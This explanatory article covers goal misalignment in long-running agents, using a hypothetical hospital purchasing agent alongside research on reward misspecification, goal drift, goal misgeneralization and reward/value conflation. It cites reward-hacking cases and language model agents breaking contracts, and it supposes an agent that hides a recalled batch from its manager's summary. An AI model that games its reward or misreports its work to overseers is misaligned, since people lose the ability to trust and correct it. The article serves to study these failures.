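# Temporal uncertainty and goal misalignment in agents that act over long horizons

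## Basic concepts of goals, horizons and uncertainty

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to bring about an outcome. The outcome wanted by the people responsible for the agent is the intended goal. They cannot give the agent this goal directly, so they write an instruction or a scoring formula, or train the system on examples. The agent then works towards this substitute, which is called the proxy goal. Goal misalignment is a gap between the goal the agent pursues and the intended goal. When an agent answers one question and stops, somebody can usually check the answer. An agent that acts for months is harder to check, because the effects of an action appear long afterwards, when the conditions that made it sensible may no longer hold. Temporal uncertainty means not knowing what conditions will hold as a plan is carried out, and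 it affects both the agent and its overseers.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital puts a software agent in charge of buying supplies for 200 days and tells it to keep costs low and never run out of essentials. Each morning the agent checks the stock in the central store, suppliers' prices and undelivered orders, then places the day's orders. Saline is one of the essentials. The wards use about 100 bags a day, a delivery takes five days, and the agent normally holds 3,000 bags, enough for 30 days. A purchasing manager sees little besides a weekly summary of spending, stock and shortages.

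### The decision process

The standard mathematical description of such a job is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it with five parts. A state s is the situation at one moment, which for the hospital means stock, prices and open orders. An action a is something the agent can do in that state, here placing an order. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward r(s, a) is a numerical score for the step, and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

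A designer who wants to turn the hospital's instruction into a reward might write, for each day:

r = −(money spent) − K × (number of essentials out of stock)

The formula cannot express the requirement that an item must never run out. If K is 10,000 euros, an agent that can save 12,000 euros by letting one item run out for a day will do so, because that improves its score. A larger K raises the saving needed to justify a shortage but does not rule shortages out. The proxy therefore differs somewhat from the intention even before the agent has bought anything.

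A policy, written π(a | s), is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it has observed, possibly with some randomness. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the whole sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted return of one trajectory is the sum of its rewards after discounting, and the value of a policy is the average return over all the trajectories that the policy and chance can produce:

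V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

The best policy is the one with the highest value. To find it, the agent must either use extensive trial and error or forecast with a world model, its own representation of how the environment responds to actions.

Real agents rarely see the whole state. The hospital agent sees the central store but not the cupboards on the wards. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore lets the policy π(aₜ | hₜ, g) depend on the task g and the history hₜ of observations and actions up to time t. Past deliveries can then inform today's order even though they do not appear in today's stock list.

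To simplify, Chen and colleagues hold the transition probabilities and the reward constant over time, and Zhu keeps the environment and the task fixed within an episode (one complete attempt). These simplifications matter little in a ten-minute game, but over 200 days of hospital purchasing, the suppliers can change, and the agent's goal possibly can too.

### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

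Suppose every reward is at most 1. The largest possible return is then the sum of the weights, S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …. Multiplying by γ gives γS = γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is S without its first term, so γS = S − 1 and

S = 1/(1 − γ)

Researchers call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon of an agent with discount factor γ. The infinite discounted future has the same total weight as that many steps at full weight, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. When γ is near 1, a small change in γ therefore greatly changes how much of the future counts.

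Rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry weight. The share of the total weight beyond step H is γ to the power H, so at γ = 0.9 about 35 per cent lies beyond step 10. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the horizon more strictly, as the smallest number of steps beyond which no more than a chosen share η of the weight remains. With η at 5 per cent, this horizon is 29 steps for γ = 0.9 and 299 for γ = 0.99.

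In the hospital, if one step is a day, a shortage sixty days from now that costs 10,000 euros by the reward formula counts for about 5,470 euros in today's decision when the discount factor γ is 0.99, but only about 18 euros when γ is 0.9. The agent with the lower discount factor would not spend twenty euros today to prevent the shortage, even if it forecast the shortage perfectly. The manager would think it careless or bad at planning, although it is following the goal it has.

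Why discount at all, then? Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, list several reasons. Discounting can express a real preference for sooner over later. It can stand for an unknown ending: if each day brings a chance of 1 − γ that somebody stops the agent, the expected run is 1/(1 − γ) days. It also damps the errors and the variance that distant rewards bring into learning, and they note that training becomes unstable and slow as γ approaches 1. That last reason is about the convenience of training and has nothing to do with what the hospital wants, yet it pulls γ down all the same. (The fixed factor per step has one virtue, which is that the relative weight of two dates never changes as they come nearer; other forms of discounting can lead an agent to abandon its own plan.)

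The word "horizon" also has other meanings. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of language model agents, uses it to mean the number of successive decisions a task requires, which is a property of the task, not the agent. "Time horizon" is also the name of a capability measure, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a fixed success rate. For questions about goals, the relevant horizon is how far ahead the agent looks when it chooses its actions. Run length is how long the agent operates. The hospital agent has a run length of 200 days whatever its discount factor, and with γ = 0.9 it would spend all 200 days looking mainly a week or two ahead.

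### Four explanations for one change in behaviour

On day 120 the manager notices that the store holds 1,000 bags of saline instead of the usual 3,000. At least four explanations are consistent with this shortfall.

The goal may have been wrong from the start, which is misspecification. Suppose the penalty for shortages covers only items on a list of essentials, and the list has an old product code for saline. The error made no difference while saline was cheap, because a large stock cost almost nothing. It became visible only after 120 days, when the price had risen and the agent cut the stock because its reward included no penalty for running out of saline.

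Alternatively, the goal may have drifted. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), writing about language model agents, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They warn that a gradual shift may cause only subtle changes in behaviour. Suppose the hospital's list is correct and the agent protected the saline supply well for the first months, while the finance office sent it weekly messages praising savings. Nobody changed the instruction, but on day 120 the agent accepts a risk of shortage that it refused on day 20, at the same price and with the same forecast.

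A third possibility is that nothing is wrong, because the hospital has signed a supplier who delivers overnight and ten days of stock now protect the wards as well as thirty did before. An agent that kept holding 3,000 bags out of habit would need correcting. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) treats such adjustments as normal, because each decision is a function of the information available by that stage. A good plan is therefore a set of responses to new information rather than a fixed list of orders.

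Finally, the agent may have had the right goal but made a mistake. In this case, the supplier switched from cartons of 30 bags to cartons of 10, and the agent kept ordering the same number of cartons. It received a third of the usual number of bags for a month, which reduced the stock by 2,000 bags.

The four explanations differ in which part of the decision went wrong or changed. An agent's action depends on its goal, its forecast and its skill in acting on them. Under misspecification, the goal is wrong throughout and does not change. Under drift, the goal changes. In a sensible revision, only the forecast changes, and for good reason. In a failure of competence, the goal is unaffected, but the forecast or the execution is poor.

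Research on the distinction between a bad goal and bad execution mostly concerns agents in situations unlike their training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that still avoids obstacles competently but navigates to the wrong place. Under the test in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a system misgeneralizes its goal if it has the capabilities that the intended goal requires but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. If it lacks those capabilities, the failure is one of competence.

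The distinction matters because the two failures need different fixes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a model of what is rewarding. A better model of the world would probably cure incompetence. But if the model of reward is biased, the same improvement can make things worse, because the agent plans more skilfully towards the wrong end. If a hospital responds to the day-120 surprise by buying better demand forecasts, the forecasts will help the agent that misreads cartons, but they will also help the agent with the faulty list deplete the saline more efficiently.

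In practice, the two kinds of failure overlap. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) observes that outside the laboratory, a wrong goal may often lead to a capability failure as well. For instance, an agent trying to minimize costs might drop its reliable suppliers and then miss deliveries, which would look like a simple lack of capability.

One could try to pull them apart by running the same task many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into a consistent part and a scattered part,

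Error = Bias² + Variance

and used the share of variance as a measure of incoherence. They generally took at least 30 samples per question, from models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the scattered share of their errors became. For those models, this counts against the picture of a long-running agent that steadily pursues the wrong thing. But Hägele and colleagues go too far when they equate bias with misalignment. The agent that misreads the cartons makes the same mistake every day and in every run, so its error is nearly all bias, and there is nothing wrong with its goal. The hospital, besides, has one run of 200 days and not thirty.

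### Four sources of uncertainty about the future

The day-120 puzzle would be much easier if the manager knew exactly what conditions the agent faced and what it could foresee. Four kinds of uncertainty prevent the manager from knowing this, and more data affects them differently.

Some uncertainty comes from chance in the environment itself. Nobody can predict exactly how many accident victims will arrive at a hospital next Tuesday, however well they understand the hospital. *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025), a benchmark that adds randomness to Atari games, builds a simple version of this into Breakout. With probability 0.15, the ball bounces off a block without destroying it, whatever the player does. More data cannot remove this uncertainty, so a world model can at best learn the correct distribution of outcomes.

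The agent may also not know how its environment works. Suppose a new supplier promises delivery in five days but is late 10 per cent of the time, and the agent, which does not know this rate, has seen two deliveries. After fifty deliveries it could estimate the rate with a standard error of about four percentage points, and after two hundred, about two. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) models this ignorance with a set of possible transition probabilities, from which an imaginary adversary picks one before the agent starts and keeps it fixed. A cautious agent chooses the policy that does best against the worst pick.

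In a different version of that model, the adversary may pick again at every step. The rules then change over time, and P becomes Pₜ. Barsainyan and colleagues distinguish sudden, gradual and recurring changes. For example, a supplier may suddenly go bankrupt, an ageing population may gradually raise demand, and influenza recurs each winter. Under all three, a longer record is not necessarily better. A hundred punctual deliveries from before a supplier's merger may be less useful for predicting its next delivery than the five since. Recurring change is also a problem for an agent with a limited run. If its 200 days begin in March, they end in September, so it cannot learn about winter from its own experience.

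Then there are states that somebody cannot see. Imagine that the ward cupboards are either full, in which case the wards will request 80 bags tomorrow on average, or nearly empty, in which case they will request 120. Both are equally likely, and requests scatter around each average with a standard deviation of 5. The variance of tomorrow's request, as seen from the central store, is the average variance within each case plus the variance between the two averages, a decomposition that Barsainyan and colleagues apply to world models:

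25 + 400 = 425

About 94 per cent of the apparent randomness comes from not knowing what is in the cupboards. Studying today's stock list more closely will not reduce it. Past requests may give the agent some idea of which case it is in, and a count of what is in the cupboards would remove the remaining doubt.

The overseer sees even less than the agent. The agent has read the contract for overnight delivery, while the manager has a weekly summary that does not mention it. When the agent cuts stock, an obvious response to the contract, the manager sees an unexplained change.

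Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford engineer interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Designing Decision-Making Algorithms in an Uncertain World* (2022), instead classifies uncertainty by whether it concerns the effects of one's own actions, the state of the environment, one's model of how the world works, or how others will respond. As an example of the last kind, suppliers who notice that the agent always reorders at ten days of stock can raise their prices on day nine. To the agent, this will look like a change in the rules, although its own habits caused it.

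Suppose the hospital runs out of saline on day 131. The manager could blame an unusually bad week, an untested supplier, a shift in the market or an uncounted cupboard, and any of these may be the cause. The agent may also have stopped pursuing what the hospital asked for, or never have pursued it. This raises the questions of how an agent's goal comes to differ from the intended one over a long run, and why uncertainty about the future keeps people from detecting the difference even when they are looking for it.

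## Goals that fail in situations nobody foresaw

Suppose the hospital has corrected its list of essentials, so that the reward now penalizes a saline shortage. The agent buys well for four months. On day 130 the manufacturer recalls a contaminated batch that includes all 3,000 bags in the central store. Nobody may use them, but the reward formula counts every bag on the shelf. Replacements would cost money without improving the score, so the agent orders none.

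The formula treated every bag in the store as one that a nurse could use, which was true before the recall. Like the old product code, this misspecification did no harm until conditions changed.

### How exposure grows with run length

Assume that each day carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a situation the goal does not cover, and that the days are independent. The chance of getting through n days without one is 0.999 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of meeting at least one is

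1 − 0.999ⁿ

That comes to about 1 per cent in 10 days, 18 per cent in 200 days, and 63 per cent in 1,000 days. A hospital that tests the agent for 10 days will almost always see nothing wrong.

Nobody knows the daily rate of incidents in advance, and a trial without any provides little evidence about it. Even if the true rate were 1.5 per cent a day, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of no incidents in 200 days. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next 200 days would be about 95 per cent.

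Unforeseen days also tend to cluster rather than occur independently, because a pandemic or a war disrupts many things at once. If they come in runs of ten and the long-run average stays at 0.1 per cent of days, the chance of meeting any in 200 days drops to about 2 per cent, but an agent that does meet them faces ten in succession, probably at the same time as every other hospital's agent.

An agent's own actions can make it more likely to face an unfamiliar situation. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a small game in which an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields destroy monsters. The researchers trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present and collecting shields made sense, then ran it for 200 steps. With the extra time, the agent often destroyed every monster without any outside change to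 the game, but it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps did not make this mistake.

In a second game in the same work, an agent earns reward by felling trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at felling always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it stripped most of its maps bare and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to fell fewer trees. A purchasing agent that always takes the lowest bid could similarly drive all but one supplier out of business and then face a monopolist, which its reward formula doesn't account for. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more generally that rewards inferred from human behaviour come from existing environments and may stop applying once the system has changed those environments. For an agent with real influence, the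 daily chance therefore probably rises during the run, and 18 per cent in 200 days could be too low.

### Why contracts have the same gaps

Economists and lawyers encountered this problem long before computer scientists did. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. Ideally, the contract would be a complete contingent contract, which specifies the worker's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall far short of this. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side intends it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop.

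Contracts have gaps because the parties overlook some situations and choose to leave out others. Thinking through and drafting every clause takes more effort than it is worth, and some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or to verify. The parties may also leave a matter open because they expect to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in reward design for nearly all of these causes, and conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. Lack of time is enough to produce them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) assumes a designer who could write down their own preferences exactly if given long enough, and notes that the same designer in a hurry is unsure which formula represents those preferences.

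Contracts still work in situations they don't cover because outside rules add implied terms. Suppose a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't cover vases, but she walks around it because she would feel bad about breaking it and knows that a court might make her pay for it, or that she might lose her job or her reputation. A robot with the same reward per box and no penalty for breaking vases has no such outside rules, so it takes the straight path and hits the vase.

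Adding a clause about vases, or even a general rule against breaking things, would not help much. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody would mind a broken vase, unless it was an object the patients held sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want agents that can predict which actions a community would judge wrongful in the circumstances, and that also count such a judgement as a loss. Human workers usually count it as a loss because sanctions hurt them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) likewise observes that the law disciplines human agents by making them liable, and warns against treating AI systems as their equivalents. An agent with no money to lose and no sense of shame will try to avoid sanctions only if somebody has built that into its goal.

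A more practical lesson from contract theory is that when one part of a job is easy to measure and another is not, strongly rewarding the first draws effort away from the second. Paying teachers by test scores encourages them to teach to the test, so a fixed salary may be better. The hospital can measure spending easily but not readiness for a recall, so it might do better to reward savings less strongly than it could.

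### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for an agent to notice by itself that its reward has a gap. A designer tries a reward out in some environment and keeps it if the agent behaves well there. The reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in that environment, but poor evidence about anything the environment did not contain.

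Their example is a robot crossing a map to reach a target. The designer wants a quick route that keeps to dirt paths and off the grass, and tests the reward on maps of dirt and grass. Later the robot meets lava, which the designer forgot about. The reward of a route is a weighted sum, w · φ, where φ records how much of each terrain the route covers and w gives each terrain its weight. The robot reasons about the designer as follows:

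P(stated weights w′ | true weights w, test map) ∝ exp( β × average of w · φ )

The average is over the routes that a robot following w′ would take on the test map. A designer whose true wishes are w is more likely to write down w′ if it produces routes that score highly under w. β is how good the robot assumes the designer is at choosing such a w′. The robot starts with a prior belief about w, then uses this formula and Bayes' rule to update that belief after being given w′.

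No route on the test map crosses lava, so the amount of lava in φ is zero, and lava's true weight has no effect on the reward there. The stated reward therefore gives no evidence about that weight, and the robot keeps its prior belief. A robot that took the reward literally would instead conclude from the missing penalty that lava doesn't matter.

The robot must then act on its uncertainty, and maximizing the average score is not enough to keep it out of the lava. Suppose reaching the target earns 10 points and each step loses 1. A short route takes five steps and crosses one cell of lava, while a detour takes nine steps and avoids it. The robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or +10. The short route scores −5, 5 or 15, which averages 5, and the detour always scores 1. A robot that maximizes the average therefore takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead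 have the robot compare the worst cases, −5 and 1, so it takes the detour.

They tested this on maps with 5 per cent lava, and the robot entered the lava in far fewer runs with their method than when it followed its instructions literally. The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw sensor readings for each cell. Both approaches did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The new method did worse because its inferences had to come from routes planned over the labels instead of the raw readings, which made it harder to identify what the robot should be uncertain about.

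The purchasing agent could reason in the same way. Nobody recalled any saline while the hospital was designing the reward, so the reward is no evidence that recalled bags count as stock. The agent would plan for the worst case, in which they do not count, and order replacements.

However, going around the strange cell would have lost the robot 14 points if the cell had been gold, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method avoids good surprises along with bad ones. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. The cautious action also depends on the job. One version of their robot stays where it is when it is very unsure, which is sensible next to lava, but a purchasing agent that stops ordering when it is unsure will leave the store out of stock within a month.

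Later work gives the agent more evidence or lets it ask for some. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines the rewards as evidence of what the designer wants. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot looks for features whose importance the human demonstrations left unclear, such as the distance to a laptop, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and requests new demonstrations. These show whether the person was indifferent to the laptop or had not thought about it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses similar uncertainty to direct a person's attention when they compare alternatives, but assumes that a list of candidate features already exists. The robot can ask only about features on that list, and a feature nobody foresaw is quite likely to be missing from it.

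### When the reward is right and the learned goal is wrong

During training, a reward signal shapes the behaviour of most modern agents, but they do not consult a written reward as they work. This allows a different error, goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is correct but the agent learns another goal that earned the same reward in training.

The best-known case comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left, gets past obstacles and monsters, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level, even though only the coin had ever earned it points. To find out whether the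 agent was heading for the end wall or simply going right, they made the wall passable. The agent went through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) later proved, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, that ordinary training can miss the right goal if the levels that separate the two goals are too rare. Suppose scores on each level lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the levels separate the goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 on each separating level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training accepts any agent within ε of the best average score, and α is no larger than ε, it may accept this one.

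Mistakes too rare to matter in training can become likely over a long run. If each training episode is one day of purchasing, a situation that occurs on one day in a thousand can lower the average score by at most 0.001, so training with a tolerance of 0.01 can produce an agent that gets it wrong every time. Over 1,000 days of operation, that agent has a 63 per cent chance of encountering the situation at least once.

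In maze experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training needed separating levels to make up about 10 per cent of the training levels in two games and about 1 per cent in a third. They also tried methods that seek out the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. With these methods, 1 per cent was enough in one of the games that had needed 10 per cent. In a game with keys and chests, however, one of the methods did worse than ordinary training because it misjudged the best achievable score. These methods also need a way to generate separating levels and a correct reward on them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to generalize correctly without any reward in the altered levels, but the agent could still learn in those levels. None of these approaches helps with a situation that first appears on day 130.

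In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, most of them in two stages with different objects. They then offered the agents pairs of objects in mazes unlike those used in training. Giving each object a single score was enough to predict which of two an agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second, even for features that were no longer rewarded. These are toy mazes, but developers train language models in several stages too, and it seems possible that a new situation could bring out a goal from an earlier stage that nobody was still thinking about.

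*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two kinds of error can also combine, when developers specify a goal imperfectly and the agent then generalizes it badly.

### Knowing what was meant

A language model managing the hospital's purchasing could surely infer that nobody can use recalled saline. More capable agents should be better at inferring what their designers meant, so perhaps the problem will disappear as agents improve, without a separate fix.

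Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk by a researcher who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, accepts half of this. Nine or ten years earlier, she had worried that a robot told to clean a room would clear away a house of cards because it did not know that anybody valued it. Google's Gemini model, she says, does know. But that knowledge is not what developers train the model to act on. They train it on a reward learned from human feedback, which has gaps and biases of its own. One could ask the model what people want and use the answer as the goal, which Dragan finds promising, but she shows a model rejecting a proposal when asked to explain its answer and approving it when asked only for yes or no. (Newer models may be steadier than that one.)

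*Goal Misgeneralization* illustrates the gap with an imaginary assistant that learned before the pandemic to book Alice's dinners. It knows that she now prefers video calls, but still tries to talk her into going to restaurants. The paper also describes a partly similar case from a real experiment, in which an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that went in the wrong order, the agent kept following, although it could observe the penalties it was collecting, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent failed to use information it had, which is weaker than understanding a wish and disregarding it.

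Language models provide more direct evidence. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language model agents negotiated contracts with one another and then had to carry them out. They left out contingencies that they could have put into words, and broke the contracts when doing so benefited them. However, they were dealing with trading partners, not the people they worked for, so the result does not show that they would treat a hospital's instructions the same way.

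The objection is still strong. An instruction in plain words lets a language model use what it has learned about hospitals, and most such agents would probably handle the recall correctly. Many of the cases that worried researchers in 2017 no longer look hard. The difficult cases are those in which training has rewarded something else strongly enough to override the instruction, and those so new that people have not yet decided what they want.

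If training has rewarded the wrong thing, an agent that understands the intention may be more dangerous than one that does not. As Dragan argues, an agent that thinks it is doing what people want has no reason to hide its actions, so people get plenty of chances to correct it. A purchasing agent that has missed the recall will report 3,000 bags of that batch in its weekly summary, and a manager who has read the recall notice can correct the mistake. An agent that understands the recall, but has been trained too hard to save money, has a reason to leave out the batch number.

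## Rewarding a means as if it were the end

Instead of writing a formula for the reward, the hospital could let the agent learn it from the purchasing manager. She compares pairs of short records of the agent's work and picks the one she prefers. She wants a cheap long-term contract for saline, so she tends to pick records in which the agent is negotiating with a good supplier. Negotiation takes staff time and saves nothing until someone signs a contract. If the agent infers from her choices that she values negotiation itself, it may keep negotiating and never sign.

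The savings are a terminal goal because the manager wants them for their own sake, and negotiation is an instrumental goal because she wants it only as a way to get the savings. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a slight confusion of the two in the reward can produce the worst possible behaviour.

### The three-state example

The proof uses an environment with three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that chooses to move has a small chance ε per step of reaching the intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. Moving from the intermediate state leads to the goal state, where the reward is M, and then back to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in the common or the intermediate state. In the hospital example, these states would be ordinary buying, negotiating, and the day of signing.

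With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the best policy always moves. One cycle takes about 102 steps, an average of 100 of them spent waiting in the common state, and yields a reward of −1 + 20 = 19, or 0.186 per step. The worst policy enters the intermediate state and stays there, receiving −1 per step.

Because the run has no end, Marklund and colleagues rank policies by average reward per step instead of discounted return. The value of a state is then the total amount by which the best policy, starting there, beats its own long-run average r*:

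V*(s) = E[ (r(s₀) − r*) + (r(s₁) − r*) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

Strictly, this is the limit of the discounted sum as γ approaches 1. Only differences in value between states matter, so we can set the common state's value to 0. An agent in the intermediate state has skipped an average wait of 100 steps worth 0.186 each, so that state has a value of 18.63 even though its reward is negative.

A proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value if, for some positive number c and some constant k,

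c·r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

The number β, above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the proxy is simply the value. The constants c and k are there because stretching or shifting a reward does not change which policy has the higher average. With c = 1 and k = 0, a conflation of 10 per cent gives these numbers:

| State | True reward r | Value V* | Proxy r̂ at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
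| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 18.63 | 0.96 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.81 | 19.98 |

The proxy can favour staying in the intermediate state even though it still rewards the goal about twenty times as much, because an agent can spend all its time in the intermediate state but at most one step in 102 at the goal. If the proxy gives x in the intermediate state and 20 at the goal, staying averages x per step and the full cycle averages (x + 20)/102. Staying is therefore better once x exceeds 20/101, or about 0.198. In this example, x passes that threshold when β is just over 6 per cent, and the agent then stays for ever, with an average true reward of −1 per step.

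Theorem 1 generalizes this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximizes the average proxy reward has a true average of −1. The proof requires a much larger M than the example needs. The example's conditions imply that staying earns a higher average proxy reward roughly when β is greater than 1/M + ε, so with M = 100 and ε = 0.001, a conflation of about 1.1 per cent would be enough. Increasing the reward for the goal therefore does not help, because it also raises the value of standing next to it.

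### How human choices produce the error

A common way of learning rewards can unintentionally put V* into the reward. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare short segments of an agent's behaviour and fitted a reward to their choices. The usual version of this method assumes that people favour the segment with the larger total reward. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give a simple case where they would not. A robot is looking for treasure on a grid, and neither of two segments reaches it. The assumption implies that people should be indifferent between the segments, but most people would choose the one that heads towards the treasure.

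Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, therefore model a person as scoring a segment by the reward so far plus the value of where it ends:

r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

A chess player who cares only about winning will still choose the segment of play in which the opponent loses a queen, because she expects it to lead to a win.

Theorem 2 describes what the usual method learns from somebody who chooses this way. Suppose she compares pairs of single moves from the same starting state, the comparisons link all the states together, and the data are unlimited. The reward of the starting state is the same on both sides and cancels, so her probability of choosing the move to s₁ over the move to s₁′ is σ(V(s₁) − V(s₁′)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The method models the same probability as σ(r̂(s₁)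 − r̂(s₁′)). The two expressions are equal only if r̂ differs between states exactly as V does, so the learned reward is the value plus a constant, and β is 1.

In the example, the manager compares an agent that moves from the intermediate state to the goal with one that stays a step longer. The values differ by only 1.19, so she picks the first about 77 per cent of the time. She doesn't mind the delay much because she expects the agent to move on at the next step. But the learner infers from her answer that the intermediate state is itself worth nearly as much as the goal, and rewards the agent for every step it spends there.

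Theorem 3 puts the two parts together. If the person's values are the correct V*, an agent that maximizes the reward learned in this way has a true average of −1 in the three-state example whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

At ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 1.01. The goal is worth pursuing only if M exceeds the cost of 1, so the method fails for almost all such values of M.

Real comparisons are noisier and fewer, and they usually cover more than a single move. Marklund and colleagues expect longer segments to yield a mixture of reward and value that still leads to severe misalignment, but they do not prove it. Longer segments should at least dilute the value, because the score counts it only once but adds the reward from every move.

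The result also depends on how people judge. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, assume instead that people look at how far each decision falls short of the best one available, a quantity called the optimal advantage. In the three-state example, every move in the good cycle has an advantage of 0, and staying in the intermediate state has an advantage of −1.19. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards loses 1.19 for each step it stays there, so it moves on. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage as a reward preserves the best policies. However, errors in an estimated advantage can give a loop a positive total reward, and the agent may then repeat it indefinitely.

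Marklund and Van Roy propose learning the reward and the value as two separate functions from the same choices. This is possible because rewards count at every step of a segment and value counts only at the end. They prove that, if the person's choices are consistent with her long-run preferences in a certain sense, the learned reward expresses those preferences even when her beliefs about the environment are wrong. According to the later paper, though, probably no method will separate the two functions perfectly, and in the three-state example even a small error in separating them is enough to cause the misalignment.

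### What a short test would show

Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1, close to the 0.96 in the table, for each step in the intermediate state, and the agent starts there with a known number of steps, T. If it visits the goal early, it must then wait a long time in the common state without reward. Its best plan under the proxy is therefore to stay in the intermediate state and enter the goal on the last step. The true return of that plan is 20 − (T − 1), or 21 − T. An agent with the correct reward goes to the goal at once and then starts further cycles.

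| Steps in the run | True return of the delaying agent | Average true return of the prompt agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 19 |
| 20 | 1 | 22 |
| 100 | −79 | 37 |
| 1,000 | −979 | 205 |

In a five-step test, the delaying agent reaches the goal and collects most of the available reward. A tester would probably call it slow and perhaps ask for a faster model. Over 100 steps, with the same reward function and planning method, the agent loses 79. The proxy score doesn't reveal this loss either, because it rises from 24 in the short test to 119 in the 100-step run.

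This agent knows when the run will end. An agent that does not know might never reach the goal during the test. That should worry a tester more, but a hospital would probably not be alarmed by five days of negotiation without a signature.

The agent's choice also depends on its horizon. With the same proxy, no fixed end and a discount factor of 0.9, staying forever is worth 10 and moving on is worth about 20, so the agent moves on. At 0.99, staying is worth 100 and moving on only about 41, so it stays. The agent switches at a discount factor of about 0.96, an effective horizon of about 25 steps. A faulty reward that is harmless in a short-sighted agent can therefore cause a far-sighted one to fail, and developers who lengthen an agent's horizon to make it more useful could trigger an existing error in its reward.

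### Where this could happen

Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. They expect the same problem in other environments where some states have a high reward but are hard to revisit, and others have high value and are easy to occupy but have a reward well below the average. The hospital's contract fits because a signed contract may last for years, which makes signing hard to repeat, but an agent can nearly always find somebody to negotiate with. Marklund and colleagues also caution that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V*, so their β may not exist outside the theory.

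Hand-written rewards have produced similar behaviour. Marklund and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the agent earned points for hitting targets along the course and learned to circle the same few targets without finishing a lap. A simulated cyclist that earned reward for getting closer to its destination circled the destination instead of arriving.

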